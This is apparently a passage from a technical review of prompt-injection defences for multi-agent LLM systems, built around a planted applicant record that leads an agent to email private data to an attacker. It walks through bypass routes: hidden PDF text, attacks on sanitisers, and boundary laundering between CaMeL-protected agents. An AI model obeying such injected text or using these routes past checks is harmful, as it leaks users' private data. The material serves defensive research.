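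A resistant model may also offer less protection when it reads a summary than when it writes one. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the shared memory and Claude Haiku 4.5 read it, the code reached the outgoing report in 2 of 3 runs. Three runs are too few to establish a rate, but they give reason not to assume that a model will treat another agent's notes as cautiously as it treats a web page.

### Defences that inspect the wrong place

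Wang also tested a keyword filter on memory writes, a classifier on the agent's outgoing queries, delimiting, and all three together. All four set-ups failed completely on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, both in the shared-memory test and when the attack arrived in a tool result, and the attacker didn't have to adapt to them. Wang attributes the failures to the defences inspecting a different channel from the one the hostile text came through.

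This explanation fits the classifier, which checked the agent's output while the attack was in its input. It also fits the memory filter when the attack never touches memory. But it doesn't easily explain the shared-memory test, where the first agent wrote the hostile text through the function that the filter guards. The same filter stopped all 12 attacks in later tests with PDFs. The delimiting result is just as puzzling, because Wang describes delimiting as wrapping tool results, which is where the attack was. Perhaps the models ignored the markers.

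Each combination of model, scenario and set-up also had few runs. Wang reports eight per combination, which would total 128 across two models, two scenarios and four set-ups, but the study lists only 80 attacked text runs with a defence. The paper is therefore more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of any one defence.

A model's response to an injection can depend on where the injection arrives. DeepSeek followed none of the 24 injections that Wang placed in its memory in advance, but all 8 that arrived in tool results. Testing only the memory would have missed this vulnerability.

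### How sanitisers fail in practice

**Missed formats.** A check on the visible page will miss text that people can't see but extraction software picks up. Wang hid an instruction in a PDF as tiny white letters, and DeepSeek followed it in all 3 runs, as it did when the text was visible. GPT-4o-mini followed the hidden instruction in 1 of 3 runs and the visible one in none, possibly because the extraction software placed the hidden text first. A sanitiser for applicants' CVs should check the extracted text, since that is what the agent will read. It should also reject formats it can't parse, because attackers could otherwise use them to bypass the check.

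A sanitiser can change the meaning of harmless text. In an example from Walter and colleagues, a request to pay a bill became a statement that the bill could be paid, and some models then failed to pay it. A filter that rewrites text can also invent content. Early versions of DataFilter removed an injection but then replaced the remaining data with a made-up ending. The developers fixed this by adding training examples that stopped abruptly. Invented text would be a serious fault in an applicant's record, so the system should keep the original for Julie and others to consult.

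**Attacks on the sanitiser.** A sanitising model reads hostile text, so an attacker can address instructions to it. Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote attacks that asked DataFilter to leave the injection in place, and at most 1% succeeded. Walter and colleagues tested SIC's checking step on its own, and a purpose-built attack got past it in 99% of synthetic cases. Splitting the text into chunks only lowered this to between 25% and 35%. However, many of the texts that got through no longer worked as instructions after the rewriting step, and the attack succeeded in 4 of 144 scenarios across the full set of banking tasks. Whatever its design, the sanitising model should have no tools, so that an attacker who takes it over can only make it pass on bad text.

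### Pipelines of checking agents

Several research groups have split the checking among agents. The published results look impressive, but the tests behind them leave the main questions open.

In *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a multi-agent defence. In one, a coordinator agent classifies each user's message and refuses suspicious ones before the main model reads them. In the other, a guard agent checks the main model's answer before the user receives it. They report that no attack succeeded against either version, in 400 runs of 55 different attacks. But 200 of those runs had no defence and 100 tested a simple filter made of fixed rules, so at most 100 tested the agents. The filter also stopped every attack, as expected given that it used patterns from the same set of attacks. The experiment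 therefore gives no reason to prefer the agents to the filter.

Hossain and colleagues say that ordinary queries still worked, but they report no benign utility figures. Their main models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, are also very old. They leave indirect injection and adaptive attackers to future work, and those are the two problems that matter most for an agent reading applicants' records.

Gosmar, Dahl and Gosmar (2025), in *Prompt Injection Detection and Mitigation via AI Multi-Agent NLP Frameworks*, used a chain of three agents. The first answers the user, the second removes signs of injection from the answer and the third enforces the policy. They tested the chain on 500 hostile prompts written by a language model and report a 45.7% reduction in vulnerability. Vulnerability here is a combined score, not the attack success rate. A fourth agent, from the same Llama family as the other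 three, gave each answer four scores, and a formula subtracted the scores for good behaviour from the scores for bad behaviour.

With the weights they used, the combined score can range from about −0.17 to +0.17, and lower is better. The average fell from −0.051 after the first agent to −0.093 after the third, about an eighth of the scale. The 45.7% comes from dividing one of these negative scores by the other, which means little because a score of zero doesn't mean there is no vulnerability.

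The one example that Gosmar and colleagues print in full raises a further doubt about their scoring. The first agent correctly refused the hostile prompt, but the scoring agent gave it the worst possible mark for departing from policy. The later agents replied with confused requests for more context and received better marks. The researchers value their chain of agents partly because it explains its decisions, so the score may reflect explanation as much as security.

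Neither study shows that extra checking agents would catch an attack that the first one missed. Agents built on the same model tend to miss the same attacks, and each agent that reads the hostile text is another target. A fair test would give a single filter and a chain of agents the same unseen attacks and ordinary tasks, then compare attack success rates, utility and cost.

### Effort to build and maintain each check

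| Check | Work to build | Work to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation and length limits | Declare a type and a limit for every field | Update them whenever a data source changes its format |
| Hidden-text removal | Write or install an extractor for each file format | Add formats and retest after updates to the extraction software |
| Instruction classifier | Install a released model and set its threshold | Measure false alarms on real data and replace the model as attacks change |
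| Spotlighting | Add a few lines of code around each untrusted passage | Retest whenever the agent's model changes |
| DataFilter | Host the released model and pass it a short version of each instruction | Retest on new sources and retrain if it fails |
| SIC | Write two prompts and decide what happens after a halt | Retest the prompts with each new model and review halted tasks |

Fixed checks take the most work at the start, since someone has to go through every field, but then behave predictably. Model-based checks are quicker to install but need more attention later. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry proposal for securing agents, warns that classifiers add delay and become less effective unless someone keeps updating them. The paper presents no measurements and promotes an alternative based on tags in the prompt, but the PromptGuard results above are consistent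 with its warning.

A small team can retrain a filter. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained DataFilter on two data-centre GPUs in 300 steps, or about 9,600 examples at their batch size. They estimate that it adds about half a second to a task, which is 4% of the running time with GPT-5.1 and 17.5% with the faster GPT-4o. The added cost is less than a tenth of a cent per task with either model. The developer also has to write code that extracts the user's request from a prompt full of tool descriptions and policies, because DataFilter performs poorly when the instruction it receives is long.

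SIC in its basic form makes two model calls for every tool result. If the database agent returned 200 applicants' records one at a time, the system would need 400 extra calls. If the agent returned them as a single text, the system would need only two, but then an injection in one record could halt the whole request.

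## Enforcing permissions and policy in the orchestrator

Some hostile instructions will get past any sanitiser, so a developer also needs to limit what a misled agent can do. A policy gate is ordinary program code that sits between the agents and their tools. It checks each tool call or message and allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. If an agent tries to email every applicant's details to a stranger, the email is sent only if the gate allows the call.

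The decision to allow a tool call belongs in code because a model's output depends on everything it has read, including the attacker's text. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same call however the attacker words the injection. Tool calls are also easier to check than prose. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and that each call has a tool name and arguments of known types.

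Current industry guidance takes the same view. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS security specialists. They call default-deny at the tool call, which means the gate blocks any call that no rule allows, the most critical pattern for securing agents. They suggest two general-purpose policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, for running such rules at scale. They have a commercial interest in this advice, since Rittenhouse oversees three of AWS's security products, AWS created Cedar, and SANS sells security training. The article cites no test of default-deny, so the experimental evidence has to come from research systems.

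### One tool call through the gate

Suppose the notification agent in the job-applicant system proposes to post a message on Slack. Before the tool runs, the gate collects five kinds of information:

- the agent and the tool it wants to use
- the arguments, such as the recipient and the message
- the identity of the user for whom the system is working
- the provenance of the arguments, meaning the sources they came from
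- the session state, such as whether any agent has read private records during this task

The user's identity has to come from the company's login system, because the conversation can misrepresent who wrote a message. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent with live chat and email accounts. OpenClaw passed strangers' group-chat messages to the model as though the user had written them. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded on each of the five models tested, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

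A short default-deny policy for the job-applicant system could look like this:

| Rule | Agent and tool | Conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database agent, read applicant records | The user may read these records | Allow |
| 2 | Notification agent, post on Slack | The user's request names the recipient; if any agent has read applicant records, the recipient may read them too | Allow |
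| 3 | Notification agent, send email | The user's request names the recipient, and the address belongs to the company | Ask the user |
| 4 | Any agent, any tool | No other rule matches | Block |

The employee asks the system to send Julie a summary, and the notification agent proposes a Slack message to her. The gate finds Julie's name in the employee's request and looks up her account in the company directory. The session state shows that the database agent has read applicant records, so the gate also checks whether Julie may read them. She may, and rule 2 allows the call.

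The planted record then leads the notification agent to propose an email to an outside address. Rule 3 doesn't match, because the address is neither in the employee's request nor a company address. No other rule covers email, so rule 4 blocks the call. The gate can return an error message explaining the refusal, as Shi and colleagues' system does by default. The agent can then continue the rest of the task.

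Both decisions depend on what the employee originally asked for. The notification agent has only the orchestrator's version of the request, which the planted record may have altered. The orchestrator's program should therefore give the gate the original request directly.

### Scoped tools, limited credentials and the three-capability rule

A developer can prevent many bad calls before the gate has to check them by scoping tools to roles, so that each agent has credentials only for the tools its role needs. A database agent, for example, can't send email even if an attacker controls it completely. Paul and Nandy enforced role scoping at the gateway through which agents reached their tools, and it added no running time. Scoping doesn't stop an attacker from making an agent misuse a tool that its role does need.

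The credentials should also carry no more rights than the user has. If the database agent logs in through one powerful account, an employee can use it to read records that they couldn't open themselves. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise applying the user's permissions when the system retrieves the data, so that forbidden records never enter a model's context. This prevents the ordinary confused deputy attack but not the job-applicant attack, because the employee in that case is allowed to read the records.

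The same guidance recommends dividing work so that no single agent combines access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An injection needs all three to steal data, because the attacker has to get an instruction in, reach the data and send it out. According to Help Net Security, separating them removes most of the risk.

That conclusion is too optimistic when agents can message one another. In the job-applicant system, no agent has all three capabilities through its own tools, but the orchestrator passes messages from the database agent, which handles private data and untrusted text, to the notification agent, which can send email. The system as a whole therefore has all three, which the rule was meant to prevent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* compares this to an older Android problem, in which one app reads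 a user's Gmail credentials and passes them to another app that has internet access.

A developer therefore has to apply the rule to every path through the system, taking into account what each agent can receive from and send through the others. In the job-applicant system, if employees only send summaries to colleagues on Slack, the simplest fix would be to remove outside email. If they need outside email, the gate has to control the path to it.

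### SEAgent and rules about paths

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presents SEAgent, which enforces rules on whole paths. Someone first gives each tool five labels, which record whether the tool acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output contains personal data. As the system runs, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each request, tool call, tool result and message between agents. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against a list of paths, each with a set decision.

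One of the sample rules forbids any path that starts at a tool returning highly sensitive personal data and ends at the email tool, with any number of agents in between. In the job-applicant system, that path would run from the database query through all three agents to the outgoing email, and SEAgent would block it however the agents worded their messages. The rule would also stop an employee from emailing the summary to a colleague, unless the developer added a condition on the recipient's address, which SEAgent's rule language supports.

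No AgentDojo attack succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1% succeeded against an undefended agent. But the researchers tested ordinary tasks on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so it is unknown how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the same rules would have blocked. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly stopped two tasks, both because the agent had read Wikipedia before it tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would be risky because anyone can edit it.

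There is less evidence for SEAgent in systems with several agents. In the one attack worked through, a search agent from an outside supplier asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the call. SEAgent was also tested on a larger multi-agent benchmark, but without labels or policy enforcement. That test showed that the checks take only about 3 to 6 milliseconds, but it did not measure how often the rules would interrupt legitimate work between agents.

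### What a signed message proves

Message signing protects the channel between agents. The software around each agent holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the text of every outgoing message. The receiver's software checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the message on the way, or if another program has sent it in the agent's name. Paul and Nandy also attached a record to each message of the agent that wrote it, the task that produced it and the earlier contributors. Signing added 3 milliseconds per message, or 45 milliseconds for a workflow with 15 messages.

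Their argument that injected instructions can't forge a signature doesn't cover the job-applicant attack, which needs no forgery. The database agent reads the planted record and includes the hostile request in its reply, which its software signs. The orchestrator verifies the reply and turns it into an instruction for the notification agent, and its software signs that too. Every signature is valid, but the final message still contains the attacker's request. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but not that the agent was working on the user's behalf when it wrote it.

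*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes integrity from authorisation. A company's signature on an advertisement proves who wrote it, but the user never asked the agent to do what the advertisement says.

A provenance record is useful only if the gate uses the origin of a message's content to limit what the message may cause. For example, text from an applicant's record might be allowed to fill the body of a message, but not to determine its recipient or start another tool call. The surrounding software has to write the provenance record, because a hijacked agent writing its own could leave out the applicant's name.

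By the time the notification agent names Julie as the recipient, it has read text that partly came from applicants. A strict record would mark everything the agent writes from then on as untrusted, including Julie's name, so the gate needs some way to recognise that the name is safe.

### ROPE and the origin of each value

ROPE, which stands for Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, compares the value itself with trusted sources. It works in four steps:

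1. Before deployment, the developer lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, and marks the arguments that an attacker could exploit, such as a recipient. Each of these arguments gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
2. For each task, a model known as the router reads the user's request, the user's account details and the list of marked arguments. It names the sources that the user mentioned and adjusts the default rules to suit the request. The router never reads tool results, so planted text can't influence it.
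3. As the agent works, code labels each piece of content with its origin. ROPE trusts the user's request and identity, authenticated sources that the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records.
4. When the agent proposes a call, code checks that each marked value appears in a source that its rule accepts. The match has to be complete, so a request that mentions joann@example.com doesn't approve ann@example.com.

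In the job-applicant system, the rule for a recipient would normally require a value from the employee's request, so Julie passes and the attacker's address fails. Ma and colleagues prove that rewording an injection can't change ROPE's decision about a given value if the origin labels are correct. The injection can still change which calls the agent attempts.

The researchers tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to revise their plans as they work. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. The agent completed 22 of 60 ordinary tasks with ROPE, 28 without a defence, and 11 with DRIFT, a defence that blocks departures from a predicted plan. Adaptive attacks, which a model revised repeatedly against ROPE, did little better than fixed ones, and attacks spread over many steps never succeeded. The adaptive attacks came from AutoDojo,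 which largely the same researchers built, so an independent test would be valuable. The agents were also old models, although the router was the much newer Claude Opus 4.8.

Attack success on AgentDyn was 0.2% to 0.3% across four models, but the rate on AgentDojo seems to be higher. Ma and colleagues list 51 fixed attacks that succeeded, 44 of them on AgentDojo. Their total of 411 ordinary runs is consistent with testing four models on AgentDyn and three on AgentDojo (4 × 60 + 3 × 57). If they did test three models on AgentDojo, the rate there is 44 in 1,167, or 3.8%.

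All 51 successes used something that ROPE doesn't restrict. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In the other 7, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from content that an attacker could write. An applicant could exploit the same gap by getting a link to a fake login page into Julie's summary. Julie is the right recipient and the message is supposed to contain free text, so the gate would allow it. Preventing this requires a check on the content that removes, for example, every link to an outside site.

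ROPE also blocks some legitimate work. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. An attacker could have altered the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. ROPE blocked something in 96 of the ordinary tasks that failed, and 83 of those failed for similar reasons. A company could ask a person to confirm the account number, but that would mean more approvals.

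### Policies written by people and by models

A developer can write fixed rules for the job-applicant system's gate in advance because the system does only a few things. A general assistant receives such varied requests that one policy would either allow too much or block useful work. Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, has a model write a policy for each request.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls according to the tool's name and arguments, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The model writes the first version from the user's request, before it processes any outside content. It may then propose changes as the agent gathers information. For example, if an employee asks the system to do whatever Alice asks for in her email, nobody can tell which tools it needs until an agent has read the email. But the email may contain an injection, which could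 cause the model to loosen the policy.

Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. The new policy is a narrowing if it allows no tool call that the old one blocked. Progent tests this for every tool with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. It applies a narrowing automatically and treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval. For example, a change from "Slack messages to any colleague" to "Slack messages to Julie" would take effect immediately, while adding permission to email the attacker's address would need approval.

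With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, however, the system approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdict blocked none of them. The result therefore mainly reflects how well the policy-writing model resisted the injections. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, attack success was 2.5%. With human review it was 0%, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would always reject a malicious address, and real reviewers make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its own rules, and the solver prevents this only if the approver refuses.

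Hand-written policies were more secure than model-written ones where researchers compared them. On Agent Security Bench, a set of ten simulated agent scenarios, model-written policies reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, while hand-written ones reduced it to 0%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against the model-written policies used a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. A developer who knows which tools are genuine can exclude the others, but the model had only the descriptions to judge by. However, hand-written policies depend on their author covering every case correctly.

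In the ROPE experiments, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 15 of 60 AgentDyn tasks with the default rules alone, and no attack succeeded. When Opus 4.8 adjusted the rules for each request, the agent completed 22 tasks, and attack success rose only to 0.3%. Weaker models adjusted the rules badly. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67 rules over the 60 tasks, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8, and attack success reached 5.8%. When Ma and colleagues discarded every change that loosened a default, no attack succeeded with any of the models adjusting the rules, but agents with the weaker ones completed only 9 to 11 tasks.

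These results favour a combination in which people set the outer limits and a model narrows them for each task. Progent supports this with fixed policies that it checks before the model's policy. Shi and colleagues state that the combination can never allow more than the fixed policy does, but their published algorithm doesn't guarantee this. When the fixed policy has no rule for a call, the model's policy decides and may allow it. The fixed policy is certain to block a call only if it has an explicit "forbid" rule for it. A company that never wants applicants' data to leave by email therefore needs a "forbid" rule, because leaving email off the list of allowed tools would not be enough.

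Progent's effect on ordinary work depends heavily on the tasks. Shi and colleagues found little loss on AgentDojo, but in Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini with Progent completed only 4 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks mostly use requests that specify the whole task. Such requests suit a policy written in advance. A company should therefore test the gate on its own requests, especially those that tell an agent to follow instructions in a document.

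Shi and colleagues also tried Progent on a multi-agent system with a coordinator and six sub-agents. They applied one policy to the whole system because all the agents worked for the same user. The policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. They recommend a separate policy for each sub-agent when the agents have very different permissions or serve different users.

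### LivePI's gate and the cost of approvals

Zhao and colleagues tested a gate in OpenClaw with real accounts and a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The gate assessed each call using the tool, its arguments, the estimated cost, warnings from an input filter and the session state. Each rule that applied returned "allow", "review" or "block", and the gate applied the strictest result. For example, if the agent had already accessed a secret, a later call that could send data out needed a person's approval. The researchers added seven rules to the built-in ones, covering resources such as email, credentials, firewall settings and a cryptocurrency wallet.

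The defence reduced the success rate of the 169 attacks in the test set from 27.2% to 0% (95% interval 0% to 2.2%). Across 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked 1.

Zhao and colleagues got the zero with a policy they wrote for the attacks in their own test set, and they say that it offers no general protection. They tested the input filter and the gate together, so the gate's own contribution is unknown. They also counted an attack as stopped when the gate sent the call to a person, but didn't report how often this happened. If many of the 169 attacks ended in a review, the result depends on whether a reviewer would have refused them.

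The figures for ordinary work are also incomplete because they include interruptions but not completed tasks. There were nine interruptions in 899 calls (1%), but they could have affected up to nine of the 123 tasks (7%). The researchers add that their custom rules did not cover many of the tools in these tasks, so a company with more sensitive resources should expect more interruptions.

At the same rate, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would have about 65 calls to review. People who see many harmless requests may start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. None of these studies measured it, since none showed the requests to real employees. Progent reduces the number of decisions by sending a person only the policy updates that expand permissions, which were 6% of updates on AgentDojo. SEAgent lets the user always allow a pattern, which creates a permanent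 exception for that path. This saves time, but an employee who always allows emails of applicants' data to a colleague could also let the attacker's email through later, unless the exception specifies the recipient.

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending high-impact actions to a person regardless of the model's confidence, and letting low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high. In the job-applicant system, Slack messages to authorised colleagues could go out without approval, while any email containing applicants' data would require it. The approval request should show the recipient, the data and the source of the address. The gate should fill in these details from its own records, because a hijacked agent could describe the email as routine.

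### Keeping the rules up to date

All four research systems need an inventory of tools before they can protect anything, and they differ in what happens when the inventory is out of date:

| System | Work before deployment | What happens to a new tool that nobody has added |
|---|---|---|
| LivePI's gate | Choose a set of built-in rules and write more for sensitive resources | Its calls run unless a general rule flags them |
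| ROPE | List the tools that change something, mark the risky arguments and give each a default rule | Its calls run unchecked |
| Progent | Connect the gate to the tools and write any fixed rules | The gate blocks it unless the model's policy allows it |
| SEAgent | Label every tool and write rules about paths | Its calls may match no rule, in which case they run |

Only Progent blocks by default, as the AWS and SANS guidance recommends. The other three interrupt less work, but an omission from the inventory leaves a gap that people may not notice until an attacker uses it. Under default-deny, a missing rule makes an employee's task fail, and the employee will report it.

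Models can draft much of the inventory. The SEAgent researchers had a model label the 74 tools in AgentDojo and then checked the labels by hand. Ma and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to find the risky arguments and reviewed its list. Neither group reports how many hours the review took. The code can be short. Shi and colleagues add Progent to an agent built with a common framework in a few lines. They also offer a proxy that requires no changes to the agent, but it can't check tools built into the agent product, because calls to those tools never pass through the proxy.

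Existing tools change too. If the supplier of the email tool adds a field for blind copies, a gate that checks only the main recipient will let an agent copy the applicants' data to anyone. The gate should reject unknown arguments as well as unknown tools, and a developer should review the policy whenever a tool's description changes.

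## Keeping untrusted data out of instructions between agents

A policy gate checks a tool call only after an agent has proposed it, and by then a planted instruction may already have changed the agent's plan. A developer can act earlier by keeping outside text away from the model that makes the plan. This protects a single agent well, but a developer of a multi-agent system must also control what the agents write to one another.

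### The dual-model design

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them and stores untrusted text in variables.

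If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model then requests a summary of that variable. The controller gets the summary from the quarantined model, stores it in a second variable and shows it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. Because the privileged model never reads any of the email, an instruction hidden there can corrupt the summary but can't start a tool call.

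The privileged model can safely receive limited information about untrusted text. If the quarantined model's answer must be a category from a fixed list, the controller can check that it is on the list before passing it on. A free-text answer could carry another injection.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would waste the effort. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains another flaw with an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to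 return a different address, and the assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL

CaMeL is Google DeepMind's answer to this flaw. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
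2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address, the quarantined model extracts it and returns it in the format the program specifies.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each variable came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against the developer's policies.

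For Bob's document, a policy could require a trusted recipient address. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the meeting notes, so it blocks the email or asks the user.

Even without policies, CaMeL limits what an injection can do, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing any untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting property control-flow integrity. An agent or a whole system has this property if it can only follow a control-flow plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values that the tools return.

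### How the attack crosses between protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL separately inside each of the three agents in the job-applicant system, an arrangement they call individual CaMeL. GPT-5.2 served as both the privileged and the quarantined model in every agent, and they set no data policies. The attack then unfolded as follows:

1. The orchestrator's privileged model read the employee's request and wrote a program with three steps: get the applicants' details from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack.
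2. The database agent's privileged model received a plain request for the applicants' details and wrote a program that ran one query. The planted record came back in the result, which went into a variable that no privileged model read.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model wrote the summary, and the hostile request survived in it.
4. The orchestrator's interpreter pasted the summary into the sentence addressed to the notification agent.
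5. The notification agent's privileged model read the whole sentence as its user's instruction. It wrote a program that posted the summary on Slack and also emailed it to the attacker.

The planted record changed the notification agent's program but not the orchestrator's or the database agent's. The notification agent treated the text it received as its user's instruction. The orchestrator's interpreter had labelled the summary as tool output, but the text reached the notification agent without that label. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering, because untrusted data from one agent reaches the next as a trusted instruction.

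Individual CaMeL does stop an attack such as OMNI-LEAK, which needs the database agent to change its plan after reading hostile data. When Peters-Gill and colleagues put CaMeL inside each agent, the attack failed in all five trials and the system still answered ordinary queries correctly. Five trials alone can't rule out an attack success rate as high as 43%, but the result is expected because the database agent's program was complete before the hostile text arrived.

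### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Boundary laundering does not depend on one badly written program. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that it is possible in almost any system where agents call other agents as tools. Their proof covers systems arranged as a tree, in which the user talks to one agent at the top and every other agent has exactly one parent. It relies on what they call the expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

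- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, and any input to one of them, some instruction makes the agent call that tool with that input and then use the result in what it sends to the other. The two tools can be the same, and either can be a sub-agent.

This is a mild assumption, because looking something up and passing it on is much of what people use agents for.

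The proof concludes that a system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually. The argument starts with an agent that has such a tool. Since the system is a tree with more than one agent, this agent must have a sub-agent or a parent.

Suppose an agent has a sub-agent, and an instruction makes the agent call an untrusted tool and put the result into its request to the sub-agent. The sub-agent plans from that request, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

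If an agent has a parent agent, the parent can ask it to call a tool and return the result, then send the agent a new request based on that result. The agent safely handles the untrusted text as data during the first call but receives the same text as an instruction in the second.

The database agent in the job-applicant system has a parent and no sub-agents, so the argument about parents applies to it. The only difference in the actual attack was that the orchestrator passed the result to the notification agent instead of back to the database agent.

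The proof shows that at least one request makes some agent's plan depend on untrusted data. It doesn't show how many everyday requests do so, or how often a model that reads the hostile text will obey it. It is useful in practice because it shows that a fix must remove an agent's ability to put a tool's output into another agent's instructions.

### Multi-CaMeL

Multi-CaMeL, the fix that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits every call to a sub-agent into two parts. The "message" part contains the instruction, which the sub-agent's privileged model reads. The "variables" part contains named values that the model never sees, which the model's program fetches by name as it runs.

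In the job-applicant system, the message to the notification agent would contain an instruction to send the supplied content to Julie on Slack, and the summary would be passed as a variable called "content". The notification agent's privileged model would then write a program with a single Slack call. The planted request could still appear as odd text in Julie's message, but no email would go to the attacker.

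Each agent is told in its prompt to divide calls this way, but the protection comes from two rules that the interpreter enforces:

- **Instruction-channel integrity:** a message to a sub-agent must not depend on the output of any tool.
- **Cross-agent provenance preservation:** a value sent through the variables keeps its record of where it came from and who may read it.

The rule about messages is enough to give the whole system control-flow integrity. If each call to a sub-agent in the orchestrator's program were replaced with the sub-agent's own program, all the way down the tree, the result would be one long program that privileged models wrote entirely from trusted text. The provenance rule matters when a company adds data policies. The notification agent's interpreter can't determine who may receive the summary without a record that the summary contains applicants' private details.

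The message rule covers all tools, including those no outsider can influence. So an orchestrator can't put a date from the company's own calendar into an instruction, and has to send it as a variable.

### Attack results on MultiAgentDojo

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from the tasks in AgentDojo. They divided each group of tools among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. The office tasks, for example, use separate agents for email, calendar and files. Pairing each task with every attack in its group gave 949 attempts for each model and setting.

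Average attack success across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with individual CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 94% of the successes without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 had 0.0% attack success without any added defence, so this test shows no security gain for it.

The 0.2-point difference between individual CaMeL and multi-CaMeL comes from about nine successful attacks, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which used boundary laundering. The number is small partly because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to cross between agents, and attacks that were would probably succeed more often. The proof and the worked attack are therefore better reasons to use multi-CaMeL than the measured improvement.

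### Effects on ordinary work

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured benign utility on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment. A language model judged the answers. The researchers left out 29 tasks that were impossible with the data available, which left 112. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed in each setting:

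| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
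| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, individual CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. Averaged over the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The effects varied widely between models. Individual CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score by 21.4 points and GPT-5.5's by only 5.4. Moving from individual CaMeL to multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by a further 16.1 points but raised Flash Lite's by 6.3.

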